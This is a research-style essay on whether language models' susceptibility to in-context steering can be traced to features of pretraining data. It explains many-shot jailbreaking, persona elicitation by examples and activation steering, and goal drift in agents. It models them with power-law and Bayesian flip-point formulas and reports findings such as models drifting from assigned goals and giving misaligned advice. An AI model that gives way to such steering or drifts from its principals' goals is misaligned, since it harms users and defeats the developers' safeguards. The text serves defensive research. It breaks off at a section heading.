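# Tracing susceptibility to in-context steering back to features of pretraining data

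## What in-context steering is and what it would mean to trace it to training data

In-context steering means changing a language model's behaviour through the text in its prompt or conversation, without changing the model itself. People do it whenever they ask a chatbot to write like a lawyer, or show it two examples of the format they want. It can also lead a model into behaviour that its developers trained it to avoid. Almost everything a language model can do comes from its training text, so its susceptibility to steering may also come from particular features of that text. If so, developers might be able to make a model harder to steer by changing those features.

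### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge corpus of books, web pages, code and forum threads, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job needs some representation of each colleague's goals, and a model continuing a forum thread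 needs some representation of the people posting in it.

A base model continues documents and does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, a short stage in which they train it further on conversations and reward helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developers currently leave alignment to the final 1% of training tokens or to measures taken after training.

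A trained model can take in only as much text as fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models a little over a year later. Longer windows leave more room for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt alone, without its weights changing. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word on its own, the model supplies the French. Each translated pair in the prompt is an example, or "shot".

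### Jailbreaks, personas and drifting goals

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the model was trained not to do. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested a mild version in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They gave a polite model up to 48 exchanges in which an assistant insults the user, and the probability of an insulting reply to the next message rose with the number of exchanges.

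*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, as distinct from the prompt that brings it out. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmless case from 2021, in which Reynolds and McDonell introduced a French sentence by writing that a masterful translator was about to put it into English. They got better translations this way than with a few worked examples. The prompt changed only who was supposedly translating and contained no information about French.

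Goal drift is a slower form of steering. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news items and stakeholder emails that favoured profit, though none contained an instruction to change the goal. All four models drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that the emails had almost no effect. However, several of those models still drifted when they took over halfway through from a weaker model and had the record of its drift in their context.

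Fine-tuning and activation steering can produce similar changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect outlasts the conversation. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it processes text. The vector is usually a multiple of the difference between the model's average activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't. Someone who can only type to the model is limited to prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to elicit a persona across 50 behaviours.

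### Susceptibility

Susceptibility is how readily a given model's behaviour changes under a given amount of in-context steering. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, have a formal version for factual questions. For a question q, a set of possible contexts c and the model's answer A,

susceptibility(q) = Σ over c of p(c) × KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

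Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The score averages this divergence between the model's answers with and without each context. It is zero when context makes no difference and reaches its maximum when context completely determines the answer. In one model they examined closely, Du and colleagues found lower scores for people and places that appear more often in the training data. This finding is a correlation and concerns facts rather than conduct, but it is a small example of a link between training data and susceptibility to context.

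Studies of jailbreaking and drift mostly use cruder measures, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers after a given number of shots. The formula is still useful because it measures susceptibility as a change. A model that misbehaves 60% of the time after 64 shots is not very susceptible if it already misbehaved 55% of the time with none.

It is easy to run together three questions about susceptibility: why context can steer a model at all, how often a given model gives way, and which particular prompts make it give way. For the "why", Castillo and colleagues offer a simple illustration. Suppose a corpus mixes text from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that predicts this corpus well has to work out which source it is looking at, so its prediction is a weighted average over sources f:

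p(next token | text so far) = Σ over f of p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

Whoever writes the text so far controls the last factor. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) splits that factor into prior odds, which the model holds before it sees any examples, and an evidence term, which the examples contribute. On this account, activation steering changes the prior odds. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 against Reddit, and each sentence in the prompt is three times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. Two such sentences make the odds even, and four make them 9 to 1 in favour. Any model that predicts mixed text well will do something like this, so the arithmetic alone cannot explain why one model is easier to steer than another.

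In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe, and tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. A data recipe is a corpus together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models complied, with a wide interval of 12% to 70%. It had little effect on which prompts succeeded. Across prompts, the success rates of two models from separate runs correlated at 0.811 when they shared a recipe and 0.779 when they did not. Jailbreaks are a different test from a long series of shots, but the result suggests that tracing susceptibility to data is more likely to work for the overall rate than for any particular prompt.

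### The argument for traceability

The case for expecting a link to the corpus has three premises.

1. Many-shot jailbreaking, persona adoption and goal drift come from general abilities, namely continuing patterns and inferring who is speaking.
2. Models learned those abilities from identifiable corpus features, meaning properties of the pretraining text that one can measure and change.
3. Changing those features would change the susceptibility of the finished model, after post-training as well as before.

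Several observations favour the first premise. Anthropic found that harmful and harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve as the number of shots grows. Arike and colleagues found that drift goes along with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context lengthens. Lampinen and colleagues argue more broadly that learning from examples, following instructions and playing a role belong to one family, since in each of them earlier text helps to predict later text. A model that had lost the general ability to learn from examples but was still vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking would refute the premise for jailbreaking. Ackerman and Panickssery produced the opposite case by fine-tuning a model to resist these jailbreaks while it kept its ability to learn a harmless pattern, but that may only mean that training can teach an exception to a general habit. Unclear instructions are a rival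 explanation for goal drift. Menon and colleagues found that one model, GPT-5-mini, stopped drifting once its instructions spelled out that stocks it already held counted towards the budget. If clearer wording removed drift in every case, pattern-continuation would not be needed to explain it.

The best-known evidence for the second premise concerns parallel structure, meaning two phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) corrupted such pairs in the training text of small GPT-2 models. In-context learning accuracy fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they corrupted the same number of tokens at random. A model that had the same ability without the feature in its training data would count against the premise.

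*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a case with Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict DNA. Evo2 infers rules for transforming short strings of symbols, and improves with more examples much as a language model does. So the ability does not need human language. But genomes are full of repeats and recurring motifs, so something like parallel structure could be responsible there too. The requirement that the feature be "identifiable" poses a harder problem. Lampinen and colleagues propose that any data in which context helps prediction will produce some kind of in-context learning. If that is the full explanation, the feature responsible is the usefulness of context, and a corpus without it would no longer be language.

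The third premise is the one that matters to a developer, and it could fail even if the other two hold. Many features may teach the same ability, so that removing one changes little, or post-training may outweigh the difference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed in their text about AI, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Adding about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the figures were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's rate to 51%, yet after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained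 on ordinary text. These results concern a model's prior odds of choosing the misaligned action. The experiment did not vary the amount of steering, so it doesn't show how far steering would shift each model's choices.

Castillo and colleagues tested steering in a model they pretrained with a separate control channel that the prompt cannot overwrite. The model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering in comparable models. This shows that pretraining can affect susceptibility, but it does not isolate the effect of any feature of the data, because they changed the architecture as well. The premise that susceptibility can be traced to pretraining data would be seriously weakened if several pairs of models, each pair differing only in the suspected feature and given the same post-training, showed no difference in how they responded to steering.

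### How much each kind of evidence can show

Resemblance between a document and a behaviour is the weakest evidence that one led to the other. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4 completing a half-written thought about a secret goal by saying it wanted to make paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this, and infer that it came from pretraining text. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify a particular document, and resemblance can mislead. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of a model's factual answers. Keyword search was better than a gradient-based score at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding passages that made the model more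 likely to produce the fact after one further training step. Many of the passages that had this effect did not state the fact.

Such an attribution score is stronger evidence than resemblance because it estimates an effect on the model. An influence function, for example, estimates how a result would change if one training example had carried more or less weight. This is still only an estimate, because nobody has retrained the model to check it. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions and two related methods vary considerably when only the order of the training data changes.

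Retraining a model on changed data measures the effect of the change directly instead of estimating it. This method needs a control for damage in general, such as the random corruption in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. (To save computation, they continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch.) It also needs to account for randomness in training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Comparing one model from each of two corpora therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of this randomness.

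The remedy is to repeat the same retraining with several random seeds, the numbers that fix those random choices, and compare the groups. This is essential for studying susceptibility because, in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, differences between pretraining runs on the same recipe accounted for 32% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded. That study repeated seeds, but its recipes can differ in source, filtering and mixture at once, so it shows that the data matter but not which feature is responsible. Tice and colleagues changed a specific feature but trained only one model per condition, and each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. At that rate, five runs on each of two corpora would take 200,000 hours.

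## How strongly examples in the prompt change behaviour

Before researchers can trace susceptibility back to pretraining data, they need a numerical measure of it that they can compare between models. Many-shot jailbreaking is convenient for this because an experimenter can add examples one at a time and record how the behaviour changes. The resulting curve is fairly regular, and a Bayesian account of in-context learning divides it into the model's prior tendency towards the behaviour and the effect of the examples. These two parts could come from different features of the pretraining data.

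### The many-shot power law

In 2024, Anthropic measured how model behaviour changes with the number of examples in the prompt, mainly using Claude 2.0, which is now long out of date. The tests covered harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 consistently produced the unwanted behaviour. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to produce it in models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral as well.

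A success rate is a blunt instrument when the behaviour is rare. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will probably record zero both times. Anthropic therefore also took the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer and computed its negative logarithm, which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, this quantity fell with the number of shots n along a power law:

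−log P(harmful answer | n shots) = C × n^(−s) + L

Here C sets the height of the curve, s sets how steeply it falls, and L is its floor. (Anthropic writes s as α, which has another meaning in a formula below.) Suppose s is 0.5, L is zero, and the answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four shots. Quadrupling the number of shots then halves the logarithm of the probability, so the probability is 1 in 100 after 16 shots and 1 in 10 after 64.

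When L is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, and Anthropic used its intercept and slope to compare models and training methods. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes and so needed fewer examples. Post-training changed the intercept but not the slope. Harmful answers became less likely when there were few examples, but adding examples still raised their probability just as steeply. The same thing happened when Anthropic trained a model on many-shot prompts followed by good answers. More of this training raised the number of examples an attacker would need, but it didn't protect the model at every prompt length. Harmless tasks also followed power laws.

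### Later measurements

Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the measurement in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found the same power law. Their fine-tuning, unlike Anthropic's, flattened the slope. With the insulting examples, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional examples no longer made an insult more likely. The difference may be due to the training prompts, which held at most ten examples in Anthropic's case and up to 65 in theirs. Some slope remained on one set of harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to comply with those at about 256 examples, roughly four times what fits in its context window.

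Newer models differ a good deal in how strongly examples affect them. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four open models between 4 and 128 examples and tested them on 1,404 harmful requests. In some examples an assistant complied with a harmful request, and in the rest it answered a harmless one. As the share of harmful examples grew, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B complied with more of the test requests. The compliance of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B barely changed, even with 128 examples.

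Measurements on models that reason before they answer need particular care, because the reasoning might mask the effect of examples in the prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, saw a similar effect after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on good advice, and a change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. These shifts came from training, so they are only indirect evidence about examples in the prompt.

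The many-shot effect is common but not universal. A flat curve is hard to interpret because the model may start out extremely unlikely to misbehave, or it may learn very little from each example. These two explanations look the same while the rate of misbehaviour stays near zero, and telling them apart requires some theory of how the examples affect the model.

### The latent-concept account

In the usual Bayesian theory, the model starts with a prior probability for each possibility and updates it to a posterior as it reads the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives this behaviour from the coherence of documents. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The paper calls the hidden property that governs a whole document in this way a latent concept.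 To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, even though it isn't explicitly trained to do so.

In their idealised corpus, each document begins with a random draw of a concept from a prior distribution, so the prior of a concept is simply its share of the documents. The concept then generates the text. A model that has fitted this corpus perfectly predicts by averaging over concepts, just as the model in the Wikipedia and Reddit example averages over sources. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each concept:

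p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

Suppose the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Each complete example is more probable under the biography concept than under its rivals, so each one raises the odds of that concept. If an example is on average e^r times more probable under the biography concept than under a certain rival, the rival's weight relative to the biography concept shrinks by a factor of e^(rn) after n examples. With enough examples, the rivals' weight becomes negligible, and the model answers "Polish" using a concept it had already learned in pretraining.

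A prompt that lists people's nationalities might go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which no biography would do. Such a list of examples is an improbable document under every concept in the corpus. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still infer the concept the examples share, provided that each example adds more information about it than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. Longer examples carry more information, so the error falls as the examples get longer, as well as when there are more of them.

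To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic corpus in which every document comes from one of several hidden Markov models (simple random processes that emit symbols as they move between hidden states). Small networks trained on GINC learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. When they removed the latent-concept structure from the corpus, Xie and colleagues found that this ability depended on it. The experiment was an early data ablation, though the corpus contained no natural language.

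In jailbreaking, the competing concepts would be something like an assistant who refuses harmful requests and an assistant who answers anything. Dai and Patel's mixed prompts offer some support for this reading. If a model merely learned the rule that the assistant always complies, examples of harmless help would push it towards harmful compliance as much as examples of harmful help, but this did not happen in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made the model comply with harmful requests less often. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges look like the work of a helpful and harmless assistant, and so count as evidence against an assistant who answers anything. But the harmless examples had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and very slightly increased harmful compliance in GPT-OSS 20B, so which concept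 an example supports seems to depend on the model.

### Scaling laws with a prior in them

Anthropic's power law describes the curve without explaining its parameters. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes' rule instead. In its simplest form there are two tasks, the one that the examples show (+) and everything else (−). Each has a prior ρ and a probability P that it gives to an example of the kind in the prompt. After n examples, the probability of another such example is

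[ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

This is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each task. With no examples, the weights are the priors. As n grows, the weight shifts to the task in the prompt and the curve levels off at P₊. K is an efficiency that lets a long or informative example count as more than one update. The formula is useful because training could in principle change ρ, K or P separately, and a fit would show which had changed.

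A fit is only informative if the fitted priors reflect the true ones. Arora and colleagues checked this on GINC, a corpus they generated by drawing documents equally from five hidden Markov models, so they knew the true priors were equal. They trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on it and fitted the law to the learning curves of those that learned from examples. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. K rose with the length of the examples, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' theory. The result is encouraging, but the test was rather easy. It shows that the method can recover five equal priors, while safety questions are about behaviours thousands of times rarer than their alternatives.

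They then trained the same networks further on documents from only one of the five sources, as a small-scale version of post-training. A modest amount of this training shifted the prior sharply towards that source and left the model's knowledge of the other four largely intact. Larger models needed more training before the prior moved. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, also changed the model's knowledge, and after enough DPO none of the curves fitted well.

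The most relevant comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B Base and Instruct, the version Meta post-trained from it. Arora and colleagues gave both models long runs of examples from three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. On all four, the fitted prior of the unwanted behaviour was lower in Instruct, but the posterior rose close to certainty in both models. They conclude that post-training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not its learnability from examples, which matches Anthropic's finding that training moved the intercept and not the slope. However, this is only one pair of models, and the raw curves show that Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base did, except on the harmful requests. Post-training may therefore have affected learnability there in a way that the fitted prior does not capture.

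### A formula for the flip point

Bigelow and colleagues work with log odds, the natural logarithm of how likely the model is to show a behaviour relative to not showing it. Zero means even odds. Their formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of shots. The constant b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γN^(1−α) is the evidence term. The remaining term covers activation steering, where m is the strength of the added vector and a is how strongly the model responds to it. Since the terms are added, steering shifts the curve by the same amount at every N.

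If α were zero, every example would add the same amount γ to the log odds. This is how a strict Bayesian treats independent examples, and the law of Arora and colleagues also implies it, with γ equal to K × log(P₊/P₋). An α between zero and one makes later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because the power law observed by Anthropic and others shows diminishing returns; they did not derive it from Bayes' rule. If the contribution of the nth example shrinks as n^(−α), the total after N examples grows as N^(1−α).

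Converting log odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve. For a while the examples seem to do nothing, then the behaviour changes quickly, and then it levels off. The flip comes where the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using five personas that post-training normally suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each one. Half of the in-character answers were yes and half were no, so the model could not match a persona by repeating one word. The prompts held up to 128 answered questions. The researchers then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, and the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98.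 The predicted flip points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

Similar correlations held for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model needed only a few examples to take on a persona, which fits Anthropic's finding that larger models learn faster from the prompt. The formula also worked for a task without a persona, where the examples taught the model to swap the labels of positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits that the model already tended to claim, such as an interest in science (0.87). The formula failed completely under very strong steering, and answers drifted towards chance.

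These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a left-out strength usually had close neighbours in the fit. The result shows that the formula describes how examples and steering combine, but not that someone could use it to predict the curve for a new persona or for a model trained on a different corpus. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that take images as well as text, an S-shaped law fitted to some kinds of context predicted jailbreak rates in others.

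### A worked example

As an invented example, let m = 0, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds of the behaviour with N examples are −6 + √N. Its probability is then about 0.25% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64.

| Change | b | γ | α | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 1 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Prior odds ten times lower | −8.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 69 |
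| γ doubled | −6 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| γ halved | −6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 144 |
| α raised | −6 | 1 | 0.6 | 88 |

Cutting the prior odds tenfold, which makes the behaviour ten times rarer in normal use, subtracts 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) from b and moves the flip from 36 examples to about 69. Halving γ moves the flip to 144 examples. A developer would have to cut the prior odds about 400-fold to get the same result without changing γ. If γ doubles, nine examples are enough.

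As long as the prior odds are above zero, γ is positive and α is below one, enough examples will flip the behaviour. Anthropic cites a similar theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which says that if models do Bayesian inference over their context, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour they are capable of. In practice the context window limits the number of examples, and a developer may be content to push the flip point beyond that limit.

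In this example, 16 shots add 4 to the log odds whatever the prior is. They raise the probability from 0.25% to 12% for the first model in the table, and from 0.025% to about 1.3% for the model with the lower prior. Someone who measures only success rates will conclude that the models differ in susceptibility, although both learn equally fast from examples. An experiment has to vary the number of shots to separate b from γ and α.

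### Which part of the corpus might set which number

A working hypothesis is that the content of the pretraining corpus sets b, while its structure sets γ and α. Here content means what the documents are about and what kinds of characters speak in them, and structure means how the text repeats itself, whatever the subject. None of the experiments above tested this by varying content and structure separately and then measuring the curve.

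There are reasons to think a concept's prior depends on how common it is in the pretraining data. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the prior is the concept's share of the documents, and the priors fitted on GINC roughly matched those shares. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to a corpus, the base model chose misaligned actions less often without any examples in the prompt, as would be expected if b were lower. However, Chen and colleagues weakened in-context learning by corrupting parallel structures, regardless of what the phrases were about. Repetition in the corpus is another structural feature that might affect in-context learning.

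The hypothesis predicts that adding text about well-behaved AI will lower the log odds by the same amount at every number of shots, as negative steering does, and that breaking up repetition will flatten the curve for harmful and harmless tasks alike. If the second prediction is right, developers could not reduce γ without making the model worse at learning from examples that users want it to follow.

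But this division is almost certainly too simple. In Bayesian terms, the strength of an example as evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one concept than under the other, and those probabilities depend on the corpus's content. A villainous line would be stronger evidence in a corpus where villains talk very differently from everyone else than in one where they are soft-spoken. Bigelow and colleagues found some evidence for this. Narcissism needed more examples than the other four personas and responded less to weak steering, and they suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal. All five personas were tested on the same model, so the general structure of the corpus cannot explain the difference. At best, structure sets a rate of learning that all behaviours share, and content adjusts it for each one. The inverse frequency effect in human priming, where rarer structures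 prime more strongly, also suggests that b and γ may not be independent.

Besides the corpus, model size affects γ and α, and post-training can too, as the flattened slopes of Ackerman and Panickssery show. Dai and Patel found another case in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, harmless examples in the prompt increased the model's compliance with harmful requests. After DPO, a later stage, they no longer did. Post-training had changed what the examples counted as evidence for, which a change in b alone would not do.

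### How far to trust the formula

The term b is the hardest to trace to pretraining data. It is easy to check against a model, since it is the log odds with no examples in the prompt, but hard to check against a corpus. Bigelow and colleagues state that they estimate b and do not observe the prior itself, and for a real corpus it isn't obvious what to count. The prior for a psychopathic assistant might depend on how many psychopaths appear in the text, how many assistants appear, or how often the two coincide. It also depends on the prompt. Anthropic found that superficial changes to a dialogue's layout changed the intercept of the power law without much effect on the slope, although the model's corpus was the same each time.

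Other curves fit about as well as the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues compared it with two versions of the power law and a logistic curve on seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The typical error, as a share of the average value, was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.0% for the logistic curve, and 16.4% and 16.8% for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On GINC, the Bayesian law was best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5% (an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the next best), but only with a simplification that reduced the number of parameters. Without that simplification it was the worst, with an error of 18.2%. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

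The choice of curve affects how far lowering the prior moves the flip point. Dai and Patel fitted log odds that rise with the logarithm of the number of examples, rather than with a power of it as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. Both curves can start at −6 and reach even odds at 36 examples. But a tenfold cut in the prior odds then moves the flip point to about 147 examples on the logarithmic curve and 69 on the power curve. A developer deciding how much effort to spend on lowering the prior would want to know which is right, and a good fit over the measured range may not be enough to tell.

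Some researchers dispute that in-context learning is Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain their test with a drug trial in which a language model sees results for 50 of 100 patients and has to predict the rest. It can predict a later patient's result directly, or it can first simulate results for the patients in between, add them to the prompt, and then predict. The two predictions should agree when averaged over many simulations, because the simulated results contain no new information. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner meets it when the order of the data carries no information.

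Falck and colleagues gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families 50 results from a biased coin and let them continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner for the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent when the continuation ran to 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, though they acknowledge that their data were small and synthetic.

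The failures on long sequences weaken the account of many-shot jailbreaking less than they seem to, because they arise when a model is continuing from its own output, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking someone else writes the examples. They may matter more for goal drift, where an agent's own earlier actions fill the context. Sensitivity to order is a more direct problem for the account. A Bayesian who treats the examples as interchangeable should reach the same conclusion whatever their order, but Dai and Patel found a strong bias towards the most recent ones. Even the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on GINC were sensitive to order.

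Defenders of the Bayesian view treat such violations as a matter of degree. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used biased coins and found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. They attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much predictive accuracy a model loses because it is sensitive to order, and trace this sensitivity to positional encoding, the component that represents each token's position in a transformer. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on the martingale test and proposes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they become coherent.

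Much of this is compatible with the formula, because the formula describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of examples for each setting, so the effects of any particular order largely cancelled out, and they note that the formula fits averages better than raw data. Averages are suitable for comparing the overall susceptibility of models trained on different corpora, but the formula is much less useful for predicting whether a particular long prompt will succeed.

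## Persona adoption and goal drift compared with many-shot jailbreaking

The argument for traceability rests on the premise that many-shot jailbreaking, persona adoption and goal drift all come from continuing patterns and inferring who is speaking. Models may have learned these two abilities from different features of the corpus. If a jailbroken model merely repeats the pattern of its examples, repetition in the corpus is the first feature to examine. The characters in the corpus matter more if the model infers that the assistant is the kind of character who gives such answers.

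### Copying answers and inferring a character

A model has adopted a persona when its answers to a wide range of questions shift together towards those that one character would give. Suppose a prompt contains several exchanges in which an assistant gives reckless financial advice. A model that only copies the examples will be reckless about money, but one that infers a reckless character will also give bad advice to someone who is lonely after moving abroad. Distinguishing copying from persona adoption therefore requires testing the model on questions unlike the examples. Many-shot jailbreaking experiments usually don't do this, because they test requests of the same general kind as the examples. The persona curves of Bigelow and colleagues have the same limitation, because their test statements express the same trait as the examples.

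A model infers a character by weighting possible characters, just as it weights possible sources when predicting mixed Wikipedia and Reddit text. Suppose, as an invented example, that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against a generally reckless adviser, and that each reckless financial answer is five times as likely from that character as from a careful one. Five such answers multiply the odds by 3,125, which makes the reckless adviser about three times as likely as the careful one. If the reckless adviser gives harmful answers to 40% of unrelated questions and the careful one never does, the model will now give harmful answers to about 30% of them.

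The financial examples fit an adviser who is reckless only with money just as well as one who is reckless about everything. Adding more of them can't distinguish the two characters, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. On this account, how far bad behaviour spreads depends on how often people in the pretraining text who are reckless with money are also reckless about other things, and has little to do with repetition.

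### Emergent misalignment from examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. Afonin and colleagues (2026) then showed that examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

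*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful text led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to give misaligned answers far more often when it was presented as examples of how to respond than as excerpts from documents to consult. The text was a set of eight harmful answers about either investments or extreme sports. On the 35 test questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial examples, compared with 1.1% when the same text was presented as documents. For sports, the figures were 31.4% and 1.4%. When asked about isolation after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the user's social support.

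Gemini's behaviour therefore changed on questions unlike the examples, as character inference predicts. The weak effect of the documents also fits, since a document written by someone else is little evidence of the assistant's character. But when Liu and colleagues added an instruction to continue in the same style and by the same decision rule, the misalignment rate with financial documents rose from zero to 68%. The instruction was also about equally effective whether the harmful text appeared in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool. A tool's output is no evidence of the assistant's character, so instruction-following is the simpler explanation there. With the instruction, however, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after financial advice in the assistant's turns, but less than 2% of the time after the same advice from a tool.

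The effect of the number of examples is harder to reconcile with many-shot jailbreaking. In Gemini, the financial examples worked best in prompts with two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. If the model were updating between two fixed characters, the effect would not rise and then fall. One guess is that a long run of terrible advice starts to look like an attack, which post-training has taught the model to refuse.

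Liu and colleagues did not find the effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and found no consistent effect in a set of open Qwen and Mistral models even with 128 examples. The clearest cases are closed models whose pretraining corpora outsiders cannot inspect, which makes the behaviour harder to trace to data.

### The persona selection account

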